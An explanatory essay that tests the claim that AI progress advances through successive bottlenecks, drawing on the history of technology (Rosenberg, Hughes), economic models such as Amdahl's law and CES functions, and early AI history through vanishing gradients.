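# Does AI research progress through successive bottlenecks that expose new ones?

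## What the claim says

People who work on or write about artificial intelligence often describe its progress as a series of bottlenecks. In this account, one factor at a time limits what AI systems can do, and researchers make progress by relieving it, which exposes the next limit. For example, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, used to be poor at mathematics. Once this became an obvious barrier, the AI companies concentrated on it and the models improved fast, as the management professor Ethan Mollick recounted in *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 essay in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. Memory was one weakness that still stood out. A language model does not learn permanently from the tasks it carries out, so it is no better prepared for the hundredth task of a kind than for the first.

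The account matters mostly because people use it to forecast. Anyone who accepts it ought to look for the current bottleneck, ask how hard it is to relieve, and expect a jump in progress when it is relieved. But the account combines several claims, and a person can accept some and reject the rest.

### Five separate claims

- One factor limits progress at a time.
- Gains come mainly from relieving that factor.
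- Relieving it exposes another limit.
- This never ends: however many limits researchers relieve, another remains.
- Researchers can overcome each limit they meet.

A single factor may limit a process while most of the gains come from somewhere else. Mollick points out that even if AI produced ten times as many good drug candidates, researchers would still have to recruit, dose and monitor real patients in clinical trials. If nobody can shorten the trials, drug companies will keep making small improvements in everything around the trials, and for some years those may be the only progress.

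A sequence of limits may also end when one of them cannot be overcome. In *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg describes the contest between armour and firearms in the sixteenth century. Protection against guns required heavier and heavier plate, and the armour that the duc de Guise had in 1588 weighed over 100 pounds without its leg pieces. Armourers could not solve this problem, and by the middle of the next century infantry commonly wore nothing stronger than a leather jerkin.

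A series of bottlenecks can also end in success. A program that never loses at noughts and crosses has no limit left to overcome, at least for that purpose. It is also possible that a limit always remains simply because researchers never get past one of them.

### A bottleneck for what?

A bottleneck, or limiting factor, is the input, component or step whose improvement would raise output the most, while improving the others would raise it little as long as the bottleneck stays unchanged. Some factor always has the largest effect, even if only slightly, so ranking first does not by itself make a factor a bottleneck. If better data, faster chips and better training methods would each raise a model's score by about the same amount, none of them is a bottleneck.

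The definition also depends on the words "the output in question". Mollick describes a study in which researchers had GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are reports that pool the medical studies on a question. The job took two days, compared with roughly twelve work-years by the traditional method. The system screened over 146,000 citations and was more accurate than human reviewers, but it could not open supplementary files or e-mail researchers to ask for unpublished data.

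If the goal is a review that needs no human at all, those two missing abilities are the bottleneck, since no improvement in screening or statistics will make up for them. But if the goal is a review with fewer errors, an e-mail account would hardly help, because the missing abilities account for less than 1 per cent of the errors. The bottleneck, if there is one, lies among the causes of the rest.

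For the same reason, a change of goal can be mistaken for a new bottleneck. The technology writer Nicholas Carr gives the example of refrigeration on his blog, Rough Type. The standard method of cooling was good enough for many years, until microprocessors and data centres gave off so much heat that cooling became a problem again. The method worked as well as before, but engineers needed more from it. Carr concludes that problems in technology rarely stay solved for long. He may be right, but part of the reason in his example is that people kept raising the standard. People can make the same mistake with AI. A user who is content with a chatbot's answers this year may want it to do a week's work next year, and will then find limits that have little to do with the bottlenecks researchers relieved in between.

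### Three meanings of "exposes"

The word "exposes" covers three different events.

A commuter knows that a single-lane bridge and, beyond it, a badly timed set of traffic lights slow her journey. When the council widens the bridge, the lights become the main limit on her travel time. They are a *known limit*, one that people had already identified before the removal of an earlier limit made it the main one.

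A plumber clears a blockage just under a sink, and the water runs freely for a few feet before backing up at a second blockage further along the pipe. The second blockage is a *hidden limit*. It had been there for years, but nobody could notice it while so little water reached it.

A family seals the gaps around its windows to save heat. Damp air can no longer escape through them, and mould grows on the walls that winter. The mould is a *created problem*, a side effect of solving an earlier one. The historian Melvin Kranzberg gives a larger example in *Technology and History* (1986). To keep soot off nearby towns, American industry built smokestacks hundreds of feet high. The sulphur dioxide they released combined with water vapour and fell as acid rain on lakes and forests hundreds of miles away.

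The difference affects what anyone can predict. If all the limits are known, researchers can plan ahead, and each success leaves fewer limits, until there may be none. If some are hidden, nobody can say how many remain. Created problems depend on which solution people choose, and a filter in the chimney might have spared the forests. To tell a known limit from a hidden one, a historian has to check whether anybody had named it before the earlier limit was removed.

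### The trivial version and the testable one

In its weakest form, the claim is only that AI research will always have another bottleneck. This would be true whatever happened in AI research, because any process with a finite output has some limiting factor in this loose sense, whether it improves steadily, in jumps or not at all. If a workshop makes a hundred chairs a day, something keeps it from making more, and if the owner fixes that, something else will keep it from making two hundred. Even Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part takes, applies to every process that has parts.

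To be worth testing, the account needs some content about order, discovery or effort. Its supporters might hold that limits come in an order which researchers cannot rearrange, so that work on a later one pays little until an earlier one has gone. They might hold that each relief brings to light limits that nobody had been able to name. Or they might hold that researchers turn to the limiting factor, and that an hour of work there yields more than an hour anywhere else. These are bolder statements, and evidence could go against them. For example:

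- progress continues at its old rate while the supposed bottleneck stays in place;
- researchers relieve the supposed bottleneck and results barely change;
- unrelated improvements, say in chips, data and training methods, each bring sizeable gains, in whatever order they arrive;
- the limits that trouble researchers after an advance are the ones they had listed before it (this counts only against the point about discovery);
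- work on parts that nobody thought limiting pays as well as work on the bottleneck.

Hindsight can bias all such tests, because after a jump in performance it is easy to label whatever changed just before it a "bottleneck." The label is much more convincing if somebody used it before the jump.

### Rosenberg's machines

The idea is older than its use in AI. Rosenberg wanted to explain why inventors work on one problem and not another, and the economic theory of his day offered little help. A firm gains from any cut in its costs, so the desire to cut costs doesn't explain why its engineers work on the boiler rather than the drive belt. Rosenberg looked for the answer in the machinery. When parts depend on one another, improving one often brings little benefit until another catches up, and competent people working with the machine can easily see the mismatch. For example, faster car engines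 made better brakes urgent, and a good amplifier is of little use with a poor loudspeaker. He called the resulting chains of invention "compulsive sequences".

The English cotton industry is the clearest example. Kranzberg notes that before the flying shuttle, four spinners usually supplied one weaver with yarn. The shuttle sped up weaving, and spinners could no longer keep up. Inventors then mechanised spinning, which made yarn abundant, and weaving was the slow step again until the power loom.

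Rosenberg's fullest example is high-speed steel, an alloy that stays hard when hot. Frederick Taylor and his associates demonstrated it at the Paris Exposition of 1900 on a lathe that took heavy cuts at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from a previous maximum of 18 to 22. Existing machine tools could not take advantage of the steel because their frames could not stand the strain and their other parts could not run fast enough. Manufacturers redesigned the frame, the transmission and the controls. They also went well beyond what the steel required, replacing a primitive pulley with gears that let the operator change speed by shifting a lever. In milling machines, the cutter was the limiting part. The engineer A. L. De Leeuw showed that cutters gave out long before the machine reached full power, and a new cutter removed 50 per cent more metal per horsepower.

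Most of these limits were already known or would have been obvious to any mechanic. A medieval case looks more like a hidden limit. Thirteenth-century engineers had learned to regulate the power of the trebuchet, a stone-throwing siege engine, so finely that they could make it more accurate only by changing the stones. By 1244 the English royal arsenals were cutting stones to exact specifications. Stones had always varied in weight, but the variation would have been hard to notice while the machine itself threw unevenly.

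Rosenberg's cases don't establish the general claim. He cautioned that historical examples by themselves prove nothing, and he collected cases of imbalance without counting the inventions that came about in other ways. His history also shows that inventive effort can respond to threats, such as strikes, as well as to technical limits. When their spinners went on strike, Manchester cotton manufacturers appealed to Richard Roberts, who in 1825 invented the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that needed far less of the spinners' skill. The employers wanted to rely less on skilled labour because workers could withhold it, whether or not it was the input that limited output most.

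### Hughes's reverse salients

Thomas Hughes devoted a chapter of *Networks of power*, his 1983 history of electrification from 1880 to 1930, to what he called reverse salients. A reverse salient is the lagging part of a technological system that holds back the rest and attracts inventive effort. In the 1985 American Heritage interview *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes traced the term to a college lecture on the battle of Verdun, where the instructor used it for a bulge in the French line that the French had to concentrate on correcting. Thomas Edison's reverse salient was at first the light bulb's filament, which did not last, and the whole lighting system had to wait for a better one.

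Distance became a limit later. Edison's 110-volt direct current could not travel economically for more than about a mile, because longer lines needed thicker copper cables, which were too expensive. He tried a three-wire circuit, different arrangements of generators, and storage batteries, which helped but did not remove the limit. Alternating current did, but it was a different system. Again, whether this counts as overcoming the limit depends on the goal. It does if the goal was to get electricity to distant customers, but not if the goal was for Edison's system to do so cheaply.

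Hughes told American Heritage that he preferred his own term because "bottleneck" was too rigid and too simple. His term refers to a front, which is ragged and may have parts that lag, advance or fall back at the same time. His work therefore supports the claim that inventors look for the places that lag, but it gives less support than its admirers might expect to the claim that one factor limits progress at a time.

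Hughes (1991) also describes a created problem in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*. In the later nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron and put electric motors aboard. Both changes disturbed the ship's magnetic compass, and the error mattered more as naval guns fired further. Elmer Sperry and other inventors responded with the gyrocompass, which magnetic fields do not affect. Hughes generalizes that deliberate changes in some components often cause malfunctions in others, which give inventors new problems to solve. On his model, the opportunities for invention disappear once a system is in equilibrium, so the series of problems lasts only as long as people keep changing the system.

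The lagging part can also be nontechnical. Early in the twentieth century, greater London had 65 electrical utilities and 49 types of supply system, while Chicago had consolidated its supply into one. Hughes found little wrong with British engineering, but Parliament had passed laws protecting the powers of local government, so large networks could not easily cross the old boundaries.

### Mollick's application to AI

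Mollick applies Hughes's term "reverse salient" to AI companies. He starts from the fact that AI systems do some hard tasks extremely well and some easy-looking ones badly, which he and his co-authors named the "jagged frontier" in 2023. He argues that a system is only as functional as its worst components, so one weak spot can make a capable model useless for a job. When a company fixes that reverse salient, the whole system can improve sharply.

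Mollick's main example is Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that Google released in late 2025. Every major AI company had been trying to get its models to make PowerPoint slides by writing code, and the results had improved a lot but were a little dull. With the new generator, Google's NotebookLM could draw each slide as a single picture, with legible words, in any style he asked for. Mollick says that for over a year models had been able to do the demanding part of the task, which was reading the sources and deciding what to put on each slide. Poor images had kept that ability from being much use in presentations. He extends the point to documents and visual communication of all kinds, and advises readers to watch bottlenecks rather than benchmarks because "when one breaks, everything behind it comes flooding through."

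This is a persuasive illustration but fairly thin evidence. It rests on one user's trials in the weeks after a product launch, and the slides had faults, including that nobody could edit them. Mollick says the generator combined two advances, a better image model and a clever language model that directs it and looks things up. Slides that models made with code had also been getting better. Image quality was therefore the bottleneck for one way of making slide decks, but perhaps not for slide decks in general. "Everything" is also more than he shows, since he discusses presentations in detail and only names the other uses.

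He also leaves the next limit open, naming three known limits as candidates in One Useful Thing: memory, learning in real time, and action in the physical world. So far, he expects each sudden advance to leave other areas where people are needed. Mollick contrasts his view with that of the writer Tomas Pueyo, who expects AI to advance so quickly that even its relatively weak abilities will pass the human level. If Pueyo is right, AI will stay uneven, but the unevenness will stop mattering for many jobs.

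### Three rival accounts

The most direct rival explanation is that growing computing power drives progress. On this view, chips get cheaper, companies buy more of them, and general methods improve as they run on a larger scale. Weaknesses that people take for separate obstacles then fade without anyone working on them specifically. "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, is the best-known statement of this view. A defender of the bottleneck claim may reply that computing power was the bottleneck all along. That would preserve the idea that one factor limits progress, but not the idea that bottlenecks succeed one another, because the limiting factor would be the same every time.

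Another possibility is that progress consists of many small gains in different areas. Thousands of people improve data, chips, software and training methods by a few per cent each, and the gains multiply. Twenty improvements of 5 per cent make a system more than two and a half times as good, and no single one of them was necessary. This resembles the economic argument that Rosenberg wanted to go beyond, that a firm welcomes any saving wherever it comes from. It can also explain sudden jumps in usefulness. If image generators got slightly better at lettering every few months, the month when the words on a slide first became readable would still seem like a breakthrough to users.

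The remaining rival account treats breakthroughs as rare events that nobody can schedule. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, Rosenberg treats high uncertainty as a generally accepted feature of innovation and notes how often innovating firms have failed. Hughes allowed for such events when he separated conservative inventions, which tend to correct reverse salients, from radical ones, which start new systems and fail more often. A radical invention may well remove a limit that people had complained about for years. To tell this account from the bottleneck account, we would need to know whether the inventor was working on that limit at the time, and whether a list of the limits then known would have given anyone a reason to expect the invention when it came.

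## Economic models of moving limits

Whether relieving one limit moves the limit elsewhere depends on how the parts of a process combine. Computer scientists and economists have formulas for the main cases. The formulas show what would have to be true of AI research for the bottleneck account to hold, but not how AI research actually works.

### Amdahl's law

The simplest case is a job whose steps follow one another. Amdahl's law gives the gain for the whole job when one part of it gets faster:

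Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − P) + P/N)

P is the share of the original time that the part takes, and N is how many times faster that part becomes. The law comes from computing. In that setting, *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) defines P as the share of the work that processors can do in parallel and N as the number of processors.

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours: 60 for coding, 30 for experiments and 10 for review. An AI system makes the coding 8 times faster, and the lab later makes its experiments 10 times faster.

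| | Coding | Experiments | Review | Total hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| Coding 8 times faster | 7.5 | 30 | 10 | 47.5 | 2.1 |
| Experiments 10 times faster as well | 7.5 | 3 | 10 | 20.5 | 4.9 |

After the first improvement, experiments take 63 per cent of the time, up from 30. After the second, review is the largest part at 49 per cent, although it still takes ten hours. Review is a known limit, and anyone with the original timetable could have predicted that it would become important.

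The example also shows the benefit of switching from coding to experiments. Once coding is 8 times faster, making it instantaneous would raise the total speed-up only from 2.1 to 2.5, whereas faster experiments raise it to 4.9. The lab could also have sped up experiments first. The project would then have run 1.4 times as fast, and faster coding would have multiplied that by 3.6, for the same total of 4.9. Amdahl's law therefore supports the claim that relieving one limit makes another more important, but not the stronger claim that limits come in an order researchers cannot change.

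Amdahl's law assumes that the share of work that can be sped up is fixed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people who work with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Agents speed up the routine subtasks, but the novel ones, which need human thought, limit the overall speedup. If a tenth of a job is novel, no number of agents can make the job more than ten times as fast. The paper presents Gustafson's law as a counterpoint, since people can use agents to take on more routine problems in the same time instead of finishing the same ones sooner. In the paper's example, researchers who kept to their old hours could write eight times as much code.

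Suppose that a lab's programmers finish 20 changes a week, its computers can test 8, and its reviewers can check 12. Only 8 changes a week get through. Faster programmers would only make the queue longer, while doubling the testing capacity would raise the total to 12, the most that reviewers can check. *Constraint Migration* (2026), a paper on AI in cybersecurity, proves the general rule that output rises only if every stage tied for slowest improves. The proof assumes that improving one stage does not make another worse, so it excludes problems that the improvement itself creates. If the faster programmers write messier code that takes longer to check, the rule no longer holds.

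### Complements and substitutes

In the queue, spare capacity at one stage cannot make up for a shortage at another. Other processes are more forgiving, and economists measure how forgiving with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is near 0 when the scarcest input sets the output, and above 1 when no single input is indispensable. The constant-elasticity production function covers the whole range. For two equally weighted inputs, X₁ and X₂, output Y is

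Y = (½X₁^θ + ½X₂^θ)^(1/θ), where θ = (σ − 1)/σ

This is a kind of average, and σ determines which kind. (At σ = 1 the formula is undefined, so we use its limit, the square root of X₁X₂.) Suppose both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1, and the first input then increases.

| σ | Kind of average | Output if X₁ doubles | Output if X₁ rises a hundredfold | Gain from then adding 1% to X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
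| Near 0 | The smaller of the two | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.5 | Harmonic mean | 1.33 | 1.98 | 0.99% |
| 1 | Geometric mean | 1.41 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Very large | Ordinary average | 1.5 | 50.5 | 0.01% |

Doubling one input adds nothing to output when σ is near 0, 41 per cent when σ is 1 and 50 per cent when σ is very large. The last two cases are hard to tell apart without a larger increase in the input.

The last column matters most for the bottleneck account, which requires the inputs to be complements (σ below 1). In that case, as the first input becomes plentiful, the second matters more, until nearly all further gains have to come from it. This is what people mean when they say that relieving one limit exposes the next. When σ is exactly 1, each input matters as much as it did at the start, so no limit has moved. When σ is very large, the second input hardly matters, because the lab can carry on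 with the plentiful one.

Even when inputs are complements, there may not be a single bottleneck. If σ is near 0 and the two inputs are in balance, adding to either one alone achieves almost nothing, so the lab has to increase both. Amdahl's law corresponds to σ = 0.5, because the speed of the whole job is the harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts, weighted by the time they take. Faster coding therefore helped in the example even though other tasks also took time.

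Writers on this subject also define "bottleneck" differently. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition, under which a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without bound only when the input to that task, or the benefit from a little more of that input, also grows without bound. At σ = 1 both inputs would qualify, even though plenty of either can make up for a shortage of the other. A theorem about bottlenecks in Restrepo's sense therefore may not apply to bottlenecks as defined in the previous section.

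### Growth spurts

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use similar arithmetic to explain why AI might speed up its own development for a while and then stall. They measure efficiency, A, as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level, so 1/A is a cost. Suppose that training depends on two algorithms, that both are necessary, and that their costs add up:

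1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI can help improve only the second algorithm. Each improvement makes training more efficient, and the more capable AI that results improves the algorithm even faster. For a time, this loop may accelerate without extra people or chips.

Let A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, so that A is 1. A tenfold gain in A₂, from 2 to 20, raises A only to 1.82, and no further gain in A₂ can take A past 2. A 1 per cent improvement in the second algorithm raises overall efficiency by half a per cent at the start, but by less than a tenth of a per cent after the tenfold gain. Work on the first algorithm becomes much more valuable, since doubling A₁ would have raised A by a third at the start and would now raise it by 83 per cent. The spurt ends unless AI begins to help with the first algorithm too.

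The ceiling is rigid because Cunningham and colleagues hold A₁ fixed to isolate the effect of AI. In a real lab, people would keep improving the first algorithm, which would raise the ceiling. A spurt would then be more likely to slow to roughly the pace of human work than to stop completely.

Their second cause of stalling is a low ceiling on the part that AI is improving. They give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels are now 50 per cent efficient, their efficiency can at most double, so progress can stall even if no other part lags. Researchers run out of improvements to make, whereas with two parallel algorithms they can keep improving the second one but the improvements stop mattering. Someone who saw only the overall rate of progress might not be able to tell the two causes apart.

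Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and less with new model designs, which take more to test. They base this on first principles and call for data on it. They also list inputs that could become bottlenecks: human researchers, data, and computing power for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers. The risk from each input depends on how strongly it complements the others. Better AI may relieve some of the shortages by bringing in revenue that pays for chips and data. Their rough calibration suggests that the feedback from better AI to further AI progress is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be strengthening.

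### Jones's model of AI in research

How much could a very capable AI speed up research if some tasks stayed with people? The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, makes the answer depend on three things:

- the share of research tasks that machines can perform;
- how productive they are at those tasks;
- the strength of bottlenecks, for which he uses the exponent θ from the production function above.

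The lab in his model divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress. He considers only negative values of θ, which means σ is below 1, so he assumes that the tasks are complements.

Suppose that a third of the budget goes on machines and other non-labour inputs, that θ is −1, and that the machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. Research then goes 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law would give a speedup of only 1.5 for a job in which a third of the time disappears. The rest of the gain comes from the lab no longer having to pay for machine tasks, which lets it spend 50% more on people, and 1.5 times 1.5 is 2.25. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the others need telescopes, particle accelerators or buildings, research goes only 1.44 times as fast.

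The change in the limit also shows up in the lab's spending. If machines became a hundred times as productive, their share of spending in the same example would fall from a third to about 5 per cent, and almost all the money would go to tasks that only people could do. Research would go about twice as fast, which is nearly as fast as it would go with infinitely productive machines.

The results change once AI can also take over human tasks. Jones finds that infinitely good machines would speed up research by at most a factor of 4 if AI takes over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, and by at most 225 if it takes over 90 per cent. For a tenfold speed-up, AI must take over about half of those tasks, however good it is. The machines also have to improve. If they start with half of all tasks and then take over the rest at their current ability, research again goes only 2.25 times as fast.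 Jones concludes that for a large acceleration, taking over most tasks is likely to matter much more than being extremely good at a few.

All this depends on θ being well below zero. Jones cites estimates of around −1 for the typical field, though they come from differences among people in research teams, not among machines. He also argues from experience that other tasks must be holding economics back. Inverting the matrix for one large regression, a standard statistical calculation, would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much.

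That is plausible, but his model allows another explanation. It has a separate parameter for how much harder discoveries get, if at all, as a field advances. If economics became harder while computers became faster, progress would have been disappointing even with weak bottlenecks. The example shows that a huge gain at one task need not transform a field, but it doesn't show how strong the bottlenecks are.

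The same averaging may happen a second time, across fields of research. Economic growth depends on many fields, so slow-moving ones may hold back the economy even if AI transforms the others. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck".

### Can progress explode if bottlenecks remain?

Economists disagree about whether lasting bottlenecks rule out explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews the main positions. Philippe Aghion and two co-authors argued in 2017 that hard-to-improve parts of the economy would prevent explosive growth, even if AI could replace people in producing ideas. In a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

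Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies a model of this second kind to AI research. He asks when AI could keep accelerating its own development with a fixed number of chips and researchers, which he calls a software-driven intelligence explosion. Earlier models treated research effort as a single quantity. He objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, even though numbers cannot always make up for ability.

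He therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can perform. Efficiency is how much research each unit of computing power delivers on the tasks AI already performs. The tasks are complements, with σ between 0 and 1.

Gains from efficiency alone are limited by the tasks that only people can do. At the value of σ that Tadepalli uses, 0.61, an unlimited supply of AI labour could raise research to at most about 6 times what people could do alone if AI can perform half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can perform 90 per cent of them. Gains from capability alone are also limited, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. If a lab's chips can do the work of as many researchers as it employs, the lab could at most double its research, even if AI could perform almost every task, because it would have only twice as much labour.

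So the limit can pass from one kind of progress to the other, and in the long run the slower of the two sets the pace. An explosion requires both of these conditions:

- efficiency: λη/β > 1
- capability: λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

η is the percentage gain in efficiency, and μ the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only people can do, when the level of technology rises by 1 per cent. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work. The conditions require each doubling of all the research done so far to more than double both the AI labour that the chips supply and the ceiling set by the human-only tasks. The capability condition gets easier to meet as σ approaches 1, because the remaining human tasks then limit the other tasks less.

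In this model, some human-only tasks remain at every level of technology, so there is always another bottleneck. Progress can still accelerate without end if those tasks shrink fast enough. The belief that bottlenecks never run out is therefore not, by itself, a reason to expect slow progress.

With recent data, Tadepalli puts the efficiency figure at 1.07, barely above the required 1, and the capability figure at 3.45. He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the simulations, and the efficiency figure was the lower of the two in 80 per cent. He warns that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, and he is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck.

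He derives his capability figure from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. He assumes that a system can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Mollick's "jagged frontier" is a reason to doubt this strong assumption, since a system may complete a long task and fail at a short one.

Tadepalli also states what he has left out:

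- computing power for experiments and for training, so neither can be the bottleneck in his model;
- AI with better judgement than the best people about which research to pursue, which counts only as a gain in efficiency;
- the complete automation of AI research;
- better data, since estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten and some of his growth rates cover different years.

The omission of experimental compute matters most here, because he himself calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. His finding compares efficiency only with capability.

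### Limits missing from the list

Each of these models starts with a list of inputs, stages or tasks chosen by its builder, so the calculation can only turn up limits that the builder had already thought of. The models can show when a known limit will start to matter, and the answer is sometimes surprising, as with the ten hours of review.

The research institute Epoch AI acknowledges several simplifications in *GATE* (2025), its model of how AI automation might affect the economy. The model has a fixed set of labour tasks, to which automation cannot add. It leaves out data, uses one constant number for how well AI can substitute for human labour, and lacks some bottlenecks that economists have proposed. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* explicitly assumes that physical bottleneck tasks exist.

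Model builders can repair some of these omissions, for instance by adding data as an input, but they cannot add a specific limit that nobody has discovered yet. Suppose that, once coding is 8 times faster, the researchers in the first example run more varied experiments and discover that their test data has always contained errors, which take ten hours to correct on each project. The speed-up is then 1.7 instead of 2.1. Amdahl's law gives the right answer once the ten hours are included, but it offers no way to predict them. A builder could add an allowance for unknown tasks, but would have to decide how many there are and how long they take, which is what is in dispute.

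Newly created problems cause the same difficulty. Jones mentions in a footnote that new tools may create new tasks for people, a point he takes from the economist Bronwyn Hall, who looked at particle physics. Computers radically improved some of the key tasks in that field, but people still perform a large share of the important ones. A forecaster working from a fixed list of tasks would have expected that share to shrink.

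## Neural networks and their rivals up to 2015

Because research papers are dated, the history of AI can show which limits were known in advance and which were hidden, which the economic models can't. But researchers don't publish everything that worries them, so a limit that looks hidden may have been known but never written down.

### Search and the combinatorial explosion

Many early AI researchers wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules, an approach now called symbolic AI. To prove a theorem or choose a chess move, such a program tried sequences of steps. The number of possible sequences grows very fast with their length. A program that has 30 options at each step and looks ten steps ahead must examine 30¹⁰ sequences, or about 590 trillion, which would take nearly 19 years at a million a second. A computer a thousand times as fast would finish in a week, but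 in 19 years it could look only two steps further ahead.

The applied mathematician James Lighthill (1973) reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council and blamed many of the field's disappointments on a failure to recognise the implications of the "combinatorial explosion". In theorem proving, he wrote, it rapidly cancelled out the benefits of faster computers. The *Lighthill Report* badly damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade.

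John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, replied to Lighthill in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that AI researchers had recognised the explosion "from the beginning". He pointed out that a heuristic, in the usual sense of the word, is a device for reducing the explosion. In the example above, a heuristic that discards all but 5 of the 30 options leaves fewer than 10 million sequences, which take ten seconds. McCarthy admitted, though, that some people had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics. Both men may have been right, since researchers could know about the explosion and still underestimate how much trouble it would cause.

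Chess shows that even experts can pick the wrong bottleneck. According to McCarthy, the first chess programmers assumed that the formula for scoring a position mattered most, but experiments showed that their programs usually went wrong because they had never examined the right line of play. McCarthy himself predicted that master-level play would probably have to wait until programmers had an easy and flexible way to put general patterns of pieces into their programs. Yet in 1983 the chess computer Belle reached master level with special hardware for fast search, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Both machines also used chess knowledge supplied by people, but neither needed the general way of entering patterns that McCarthy had in mind.

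Nobody solved the combinatorial explosion. Programmers kept it manageable in particular tasks with heuristics and faster machines, and most of them gave up on a single program that could solve any everyday problem by reasoning from general axioms.

### Rules from experts

Lighthill noticed that programs succeeded only when programmers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about the problem. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds from mass-spectrometer data. A program can use this knowledge to ignore some branches of its search, which reduces the combinatorial explosion, but people have to supply the knowledge.

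McCarthy had already described this difficulty, writing that most AI researchers believed they needed better ways to represent knowledge in a program before they could make much progress on having programs acquire it automatically. This is one of the bolder forms of the bottleneck claim because it specifies the order in which researchers have to solve the problems. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Edward Feigenbaum (1977) listed acquiring, representing and using experts' knowledge among the important problems in building systems that rely on it. Researchers therefore knew that the difficulty of getting rules from experts was a limit by the time companies began to buy "expert systems" in large numbers in the 1980s.

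XCON was one of the most successful of these systems. Digital Equipment Corporation began using it around 1980 to check customers' orders and work out which components each computer needed. It grew from several hundred rules to many thousands, and whenever the company changed its products, staff had to write new rules and revise old ones. This upkeep was a created problem, because it arose only once the rules had been written.

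By the mid-1980s, some researchers in the field were warning against inflated hopes. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, compared expectations with the results of projects and proposed guidelines for choosing suitable applications. Such advice can help a company avoid the limit but does not remove it.

Researchers could get round the limit by having programs learn from examples. Lighthill had written that the recognition of handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach". In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten zip codes without an expert having to explain how to tell the digits apart. Researchers bypassed the problem of extracting rules for this kind of task, but not for XCON's. A computer maker knows its own specifications, and past orders would have been a poor guide to products it had just introduced.

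### The perceptron and backpropagation

A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. The perceptron, a network from the 1950s, had only one layer of adjustable weights. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such networks could not do some simple tasks.

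The best-known example is detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a unit fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold t, where each x is 1 if its input is on and 0 if it is off.

- The unit must not fire when both inputs are off, so t cannot be negative.
- It must fire when only one input is on, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t.
- Then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, so the unit fires when both inputs are on, which is wrong.

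Adding a layer between the inputs and the output, called a hidden layer, removes the difficulty. One hidden unit can detect whether at least one input is on, and another whether both are. The output unit fires if the first unit fires and the second does not. A hidden layer can also be used to detect whether an odd number of inputs are on, for any number of inputs, but it may have to be large. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Training Very Deep Networks*, note that a network that reads the inputs one at a time needs only 3 units and 5 weights for this task.

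The next problem, already known, was how to train the hidden layer. A wrong answer shows that something in the network should change, but not which hidden unit caused the error. Minsky and Papert discussed adding more layers but doubted that this would help much.

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a solution, backpropagation, in 1986. The method works backwards from the output to calculate how much a small change in each weight would change the error, a quantity called a gradient. Training then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Paul Werbos had set out the method in his 1974 thesis, so a solution existed for over a decade before most researchers used it.

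### Vanishing gradients

To reach an early layer, backpropagation multiplies together the slopes of all the layers after it. Most networks of the time used the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Its slope is never more than 0.25. Over ten layers, the slopes multiply to at most

0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

The first layer may therefore receive less than a millionth of the original signal, so it hardly learns. The product also includes the weights. Large weights can offset the small slopes, but they can also make the gradients explode.

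In practice the slopes are often well below 0.25. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) explains that the sigmoid is almost flat for large positive or negative inputs, and that changes in earlier layers during training tend to push later units into those flat regions. If the average slope is 0.1, ten layers reduce the signal to a ten-billionth of its original size.

Sepp Hochreiter analysed the problem in his 1991 diploma thesis, as did Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi in a 1994 paper. Both analyses concerned recurrent networks, which apply the same layer at each step of a sequence, so they behave like very deep networks when the sequence is long.

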